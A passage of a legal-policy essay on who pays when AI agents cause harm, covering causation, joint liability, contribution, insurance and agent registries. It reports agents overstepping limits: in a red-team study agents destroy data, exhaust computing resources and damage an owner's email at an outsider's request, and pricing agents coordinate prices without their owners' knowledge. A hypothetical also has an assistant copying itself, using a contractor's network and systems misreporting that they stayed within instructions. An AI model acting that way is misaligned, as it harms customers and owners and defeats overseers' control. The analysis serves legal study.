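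The shops may also suffer from the crash, but their claims against each other are weaker than the food owners' claims against them. Shavell would hold drivers strictly liable to pedestrians but doesn't propose the same for collisions between drivers. The food owners are like pedestrians, and the shops are like drivers who all helped cause a collision.

Strict liability for deployers also does not cover damage that an agent does to its own deployer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and broad control of their own computers, and had 20 researchers try to break them over two weeks. The agents took destructive actions and used up computing resources without limit. In one case, an agent damaged its owner's email system after a request from someone else. Shapira and colleagues asked whether the fault lay with that person, the agent, the owner,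 the makers of the agent software or the company behind the model. Strict liability would quickly settle an outsider's claim against the deployer, but it gives an owner who deployed the agent no one else to claim against.

### Useful agents, insurance and small shops

Trade groups warned that AB 316 would discourage investment, an objection that would be stronger against true strict liability. Shavell argues that discouraging an activity is desirable when its harm exceeds its benefits. But in his model, the firm receives all the benefits, while an agent may also help customers.

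Suppose agents reduce waste and lower prices by 20 cents in nine markets the size of the one the four shops share, saving customers about $240,000 a year in each. In a tenth market, they raise the price to $15. Customers in the nine markets gain $2.16 million, nearly as much as those in the tenth lose. The firms would owe $2.52 million for the tenth market and get no credit for the savings in the other nine. If they couldn't tell in advance where the agents would coordinate, they might stop using them in all ten. This is a good reason to apply strict liability first in markets with few sellers, where coordination is most likely.

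Insurance could make rare losses bearable, but AI agents are difficult to insure because many can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of owing $630,000. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $6.3 million. If all the shops' agents use the same model and one update makes them coordinate, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then owe $630 million at once. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

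Overcharges are less threatening than this suggests, because they also bring in money. Revenue from the high price would cover all but $180,000 of the $630,000 that a shop owed its customers. Spoiled food and crashed servers bring in nothing. Compulsory insurance would therefore be more useful for damage to other people's property than for high prices.

Small firms pose a different problem because they can't lose more than their assets. A shop with $60,000 in assets has little more reason to prevent a $250,000 accident than a $60,000 one. Exempting small firms would be worse, since they often compete in local markets with only a few sellers.

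A cap on liability might make the risk manageable. *Operational Agency* mentions a Roman precedent in which a master let a slave run a business with a separate fund. If the master hadn't ordered a deal, creditors could generally claim only up to the value of the fund. A legislature could similarly limit a small shop's liability to the money it had put under its agent's control, but shops would then have a reason to keep that amount low. A fixed minimum, backed by insurance, would be harder to avoid.

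## Who pays when several firms' agents cause one harm

If a legislature gives the four shops' customers a right to recover the overcharge, a court still has to decide how much of the $2.52 million each shop owes. Each customer bought from one shop, but the price depended on all four agents, and one or more shops may have no money.

### Would the price have been $15 anyway?

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. An act can be a cause without being enough by itself, so it doesn't help a shop to argue that its agent alone could never have held the price at $15. If two speeding cars collide and one spins into a pedestrian, both drivers caused the injury, although neither would have done so alone.

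The shop has a better defence if the other three agents would have stayed at $15 whatever it did. If it had used the short-sighted program, it would have charged $13.20, and each of the others would have sold 11,500 units a month at $15 and earned $57,500. That is more than the $50,000 each earns when all four compete, so they might well have stayed at $15.

If every shop can prove this, the usual test of causation leaves part of the loss unassigned. Each shop caused $1.80 a unit of its own customers' loss, because they would have saved that much if it had competed. But no single shop caused the other $1.20 a unit, which comes to about $1 million a year across the market.

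If the other agents would instead have followed the price down to $12, each shop's agent was a but-for cause of the entire $2.52 million. An expert could test this by copying the market, as Tran and Yu did, and replacing one agent.

Tort law has an exception for cases where any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Sebok (2024) explains that this is a completed tort under section 27 of the American Law Institute's restatement on physical and emotional harm.

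Section 27 addresses acts that would each have been enough to cause the harm alone, and no single pricing agent's act was enough. But the restatement's commentary extends it to a case where three people carelessly lean on a parked car and send it down a mountain, when any two of them would have been enough. The underlying rule is the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). As *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes it, a careless act is a cause if it belongs to a group of careless acts that was sufficient for the injury but would not have been sufficient without that act. If any three agents can hold the price at $15 and two cannot, all four agents pass this test.

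This is the right approach for the shops, but a legislature would probably have to write it into the statute. Section 27, which Open Casebook reproduces, covers only "physical harm". Courts seldom use the exception, and Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) reported that critics were urging the Institute to drop it.

Liability is harder to assign in a mixed market, where, for example, only one shop uses an agent and human managers at the other three lawfully keep their prices at $15 by watching each other. American courts disagreed about the equivalent problem with two fires. In 1898 Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused to hold a railway liable if the other fire had an innocent origin, while Minnesota's took the opposite view in 1920. The restatement follows Minnesota on causation, according to Sebok's *Damages*. For prices, Wisconsin's answer seems fairer, because customers of the three human-run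 shops would have paid $15 whatever program the fourth shop had used.

### Acting in concert

A person who joins a common plan to commit a tort is liable for what the others do. Using this rule would avoid most of the causation problems, but the customers would again have to prove an agreement, which they couldn't do before.

The agreement can be tacit, but it has to exist. In the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage, which she blamed for her tumour. She alleged that the companies had relied on one another's tests and taken advantage of one another's marketing. The court held that this did not amount to a tacit understanding to test badly or give inadequate warnings. Four agents that read one another's prices and profit from one another's restraint look much like those companies.

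A defendant can also be liable for substantially assisting someone else's tort, if the defendant's own conduct breached a duty to the victim. An agent that stays at $15 assists the other shops, since they would lose customers if it charged less. The customers would still need a law under which the agent's shop breached a duty to them by running it, such as a duty to test it with other agents.

### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

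In the California Supreme Court case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired towards a companion 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can", since otherwise both would have escaped liability by blaming each other. Neither could show that the pellet wasn't his, so the court held each liable for the whole injury.

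Alternative liability helps a victim who can't prove which of several wrongdoers caused the harm, by making each of them prove that it didn't. Customers overcharged by shops' pricing agents don't need this help, because their receipts show who charged them. It would be more useful if one of two agents had sent the request that crashed a server and the logs were gone. The victim would still have to show that both deployers had done something wrong, and would normally have to sue everyone who might have caused the harm.

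About 200 companies had made DES, but only five were involved in the appeal in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, so the company whose drug injured the plaintiff might not have been in court. The court therefore extended the hunters' rule so that each producer pays in proportion to its market share if nobody can identify the maker of the drug that caused the injury. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that plaintiffs could collect large sums without proving that any defendant had probably injured them.

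The companies sued must together have a substantial share of the market. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that 10 percent was too little. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court added that each company owes only its market share of the damages, even if the plaintiff can't collect the rest.

Market-share liability suits cases in which thousands of similar agents together overload a system. Suppose agents crash a refrigerated warehouse's computer and cause $250,000 of damage to food and equipment. The surviving logs show only how many requests each firm's agents sent that week. A firm whose agents sent 2 percent of the requests would pay 2 percent of the damages, or $5,000. This split is rough, because requests sent at the busiest moment did more harm than others, but no one has to determine which request crashed the computer. Market-share liability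 also gives each firm a reason to make its agents send fewer requests.

### When one shop can't pay

Under joint and several liability, customers can collect their whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. Courts have traditionally imposed it when several wrongdoers cause one indivisible harm, although many US states have restricted it since the 1980s.

The overcharge seems divisible, since the receipts show that each of the four shops overcharged its customers by $630,000. A court could reasonably order each shop to repay only its own customers. The counterargument is that no shop's customers would have paid $15 if all the other shops had competed. Antitrust law accepts this reasoning for cartels and makes each member liable for the overcharges on the others' sales.

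The choice matters most when a shop has gone bankrupt. The table assumes that the solvent shops share the bill equally.

| Insolvent shops | Separate liability: customers recover | Joint and several: customers recover | Joint and several: each solvent shop pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.52 million | $2.52 million | $630,000 |
| One | $1.89 million | $2.52 million | $840,000 |
| Two | $1.26 million | $2.52 million | $1.26 million |
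| Three | $630,000 | $2.52 million | $2.52 million |

If one shop is insolvent, separate liability leaves its customers with the whole $630,000 shortfall. Joint and several liability shifts that loss to the other three shops. They can bear it more easily than customers who each lost $36, and the shops' agents helped keep the price up.

But the last row is hard to defend for a shop that intended nothing. It would pay $2.52 million after earning an extra $450,000, because three businesses it had never dealt with went bankrupt. Unlike a cartel member, it didn't choose those businesses as partners. A legislature might therefore cap each shop's bill at, say, twice its own customers' loss, which would still cover every customer's loss if no more than two of the four shops failed.

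### Sharing the bill

A defendant that pays more than its share of damages can often make the other wrongdoers reimburse it, which lawyers call contribution. US antitrust law doesn't allow this. In the leading case, *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a buyer of concrete in the New Orleans area sued one supplier for price fixing, and the supplier tried to make three alleged partners share the damages. By then 39 states allowed contribution in ordinary tort cases, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow it in this case because Congress had not provided for it in the antitrust laws.

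The Court described the policy arguments without choosing between them. Supporters of contribution said that it seemed fair and gave a defendant a reason to produce evidence against the others. Opponents replied that a firm will think harder about joining a cartel if it might have to pay everyone's share, a prospect the Court compared to "Russian roulette".

That reply is weak when nobody decided to join anything. At the earlier stage of the same case, *Wilson P. Abraham Construction Corp. v. Texas Industries, Inc.*, Judge Morgan, in the minority, argued that a firm that broke antitrust law unintentionally should be able to seek contribution. Four shops whose agents had agreed on a minimum price without their owners' knowledge would fit his exception well.

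Without contribution, how much a shop pays can depend more on when it settles than on what it did. Suppose those agents' messages count as an agreement, so that the customers can claim $7.56 million in treble damages. Three shops settle early for $300,000 each. Courts generally subtract settlements after tripling the damages, so the fourth shop could owe $6.66 million, almost 15 times its extra profit. It would be under great pressure to settle even if it had a good defence.

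If courts allow contribution, they must decide how to divide the damages. The Supreme Court listed several possible bases, including market share, profit, each firm's role and equal shares. Suppose the shop that first raised its price makes 10 percent of the sales and the other three make 30 percent each. That shop would pay $252,000 if the court divided the damages by sales and $630,000 if it divided them equally. It might pay even more if the court divided them by role, although the price leader in Lee's simulations earned less than the models that undercut it. Extra profit seems the best basis, because it measures what each shop gained and doesn't require a judge to decide which agent led.

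The EU already lets cartel members recover contributions from each other according to their relative responsibility for the harm. Its 2014 directive on antitrust damages also partly shields some small firms with less than 5 percent of the market from joint liability that would ruin them. Each of the four shops has 25 percent of the market, so they would not qualify.

### How high damages must be to deter

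The four shops together gain $1.8 million a year and cost their customers $2.52 million. A rule removes the financial benefit of coordination if:

chance of paying × multiple of damages × $2.52 million > $1.8 million

With single damages, the chance of paying has to exceed about 71 percent. With treble damages, about 24 percent is enough.

| Chance that the shops have to pay | Multiple of damages needed |
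|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 7.1 |

A firm is less likely to pay damages than to get caught. If half of such cases come to light and customers win half of those, its chance of paying is 25 percent, and treble damages barely deter it.

These sums can influence an owner's decision about whether to buy, test or switch off an agent. They might also influence the agent, but the experiments by Garra and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave mixed results even with immediate penalties, so a legislature shouldn't assume that an agent will respond to a lawsuit that might come four years later.

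The Supreme Court said in *Texas Industries* that treble damages show an intent to punish past violations and deter future ones. Punishment is inappropriate if the owner neither knew nor had reason to know what the agent was doing. Deterrence is a better reason to multiply damages, because it doesn't depend on blame and the larger award makes up for cases that nobody catches. But the shop that is caught would still pay for undetected coordination elsewhere, and that is difficult to justify to an owner who had tested the agent and watched its margins. It is much easier to justify for an owner who ignored an alert or deleted the logs, which also made the coordination harder to detect.

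### Giving up the profit

A gentler remedy is to make each shop hand over its extra $450,000. This leaves each owner no worse off than if the shops had competed, so it needs no finding of fault. Each shop gives up only its own gain, so none has to pay for another.

But taking away the shops' profit hardly deters coordination. If they are certain to lose the profit, they break even, and if they have a 50 percent chance of losing it, they still expect to keep $900,000 a year between them. Their customers also remain $720,000 short. The remedy is useless after a crash from which nobody profited.

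Giving up the profit is a sensible minimum for the period before an owner could have known about the coordination. After that, full damages would make more sense, multiplied if the owner concealed the coordination. In the US, this would probably require a new statute, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC had long used to recover money through the courts allows only orders about future conduct.

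### The model's developer and the marketplace

If all four agents run on the same model, its developer is an obvious fifth defendant. It may be the only company that could have seen the pattern in many markets at once.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would put most of the responsibility on whoever receives a service, because they chose to rely on it. He argues that the software running an agent doesn't have to act on what the language model suggests, and that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for using it. This gives a clear answer when a supplier's tool damages one customer's files. It is less helpful for the four shops, because each shop's agent receives the other three's prices and sends back its own, so every shop both influences the others and is influenced by them. Burgess himself expects that tracing responsibility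 will seldom lead to a single culprit.

Making the developer liable for a limited share of the harm might work better than making it liable for all or none of it. Suppose a vendor supplies the four agents for $5,000 a year each, and a court assigns it 20 percent of the overcharge, or $504,000. If the chance of coordination is 10 percent a year, the vendor would expect to pay $50,400 a year, or $12,600 per shop. It would have to charge these shops more than three times as much or sell them an agent that is less likely to coordinate. Either result would be useful, provided the vendor can tell which markets are risky and doesn't raise its price for everyone.

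The vendor, though, should be liable only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, customers would probably sue the richest defendant first, and a vendor that was 20 percent responsible could have to pay the shares of four bankrupt shops.

An online marketplace where the agents meet can also see all four sets of prices. If it takes a percentage of sales, it earns less when the shops charge $15, so it has no extra profit to give up and some reason to help stop the coordination. Making it pay part of the overcharge automatically would be unfair, but it could reasonably owe something if it noticed the coordination and ignored it, or designed a feature that made undercutting pointless.

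The operator's responsibility is clearer when a system fails, because the operator sets the limits on traffic. Nasdaq's systems malfunctioned during Facebook's initial public offering in 2012. The exchange later set aside $62 million to compensate trading firms, though UBS alone had lost more than $350 million. A legislature that relies on platforms to pay would need to decide whether to let them cap their liability.

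### Agents that nobody can trace

So far, the customers have known whom to sue, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a case where that might be unclear. A man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, every surviving system reports that it stayed within its instructions, and nobody claims ownership of the agent that approved the connection.

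Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity groups AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both because even a careful owner can't watch everything an agent does.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves in a public registry. The agent in charge would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses could check a permission against the registry in well under a second, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Investigators could trace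 a harmful action back through the permissions to the A-corp and its owners.

Copying an agent would no longer hide who is responsible, because seventeen copies using one A-corp's permissions would count as one defendant. The A-corp couldn't argue that a rogue copy had exceeded its authority. A copy that escaped without permissions would struggle to buy computing power from legitimate sellers.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to take precautions on their own. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and a court can take both away. The agents in charge would therefore share control only with agents they trusted, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. This prediction is plausible for capable agents that plan ahead, but the pricing experiments give it only mixed support.

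Registration would help the owners of the spoiled food much more than the shops' customers, who already know which shops they bought from. Four registered A-corps could still settle on a price of $15, and they would have a reason to avoid it only if the law made charging it costly.

Identical agents also complicate the incentives. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins who are both happy as long as either gets what she wants, and conclude that the law should punish both because punishing only one would achieve nothing. Agents built on the same model but working for different shops could conceivably behave like this, which would be an argument for joint liability. That argument is weak at present because each shop tells its agent to pursue the shop's own profit.

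The largest weakness is limited liability. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If a shop put $50,000 into its pricing A-corp and withdrew the profits every month, only $50,000 might be available to cover its customers' loss of $630,000. Courts can sometimes reach the owners' other assets when a company has too little capital. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily, and are willing to abandon limited liability if it works badly. A minimum capital requirement, set before the agent starts work, would be more predictable.

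They doubt that firms would register enough agents voluntarily, since some people prefer anonymity and accident victims never choose whom they deal with. They would eventually require registration for agents that act in public and make businesses check it. Businesses that didn't check could be jointly liable, so a website that let an unregistered agent place orders could owe compensation for what the agent did. This would give websites a strong incentive to check, but it would be harsh on small ones that can't reliably tell an agent from a person. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version that begins with areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

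### Insurance and compensation funds

Even if a registry identifies an agent's owner, the owner may be unable to pay for the harm. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and a registry could similarly refuse to register uninsured agents.

Compulsory insurance could backfire when the harm is high prices. If an insurer paid a shop's whole $630,000 bill, the shop would keep its extra $450,000, and coordination would be profitable even if customers won every case. US courts often refuse to let insurance cover the return of improper gains. Where they refuse, only the remaining $180,000 would be insurable.

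Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a good deal of power. They could demand joint tests or charge less for agents that wait between requests, and they might do this faster than a regulator. But insurers have few past claims to learn from and could refuse to cover new agents, in which case a legal requirement to buy insurance would effectively ban those agents.

A compensation fund can pay when there is no insurer to claim from. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Suppose investigators can trace the agents that sent 80 percent of the requests in the warehouse crash. If each firm pays in proportion to its share of the requests, the victims will be $50,000 short. A levy of $5 on each of 10,000 registered agents would cover the gap without making the traceable firms pay for the untraced ones.

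A flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful, so it should cover only losses that no identifiable firm can pay. Charging by the number of requests an agent sends would be better, though firms could easily avoid the charge by splitting the work among unregistered agents.

Funds can also run out when many agents fail together. The Price-Anderson Act partly addresses this problem for the US nuclear industry by making every reactor operator contribute after a large accident at any plant. That works because one reactor's accident normally leaves the other operators able to pay. If one model update caused a thousand firms' agents to crash systems on the same day, the firms asked to refill the fund would be the ones that already owed the money. A government would have to decide beforehand whether to lend to the fund or let victims go unpaid.
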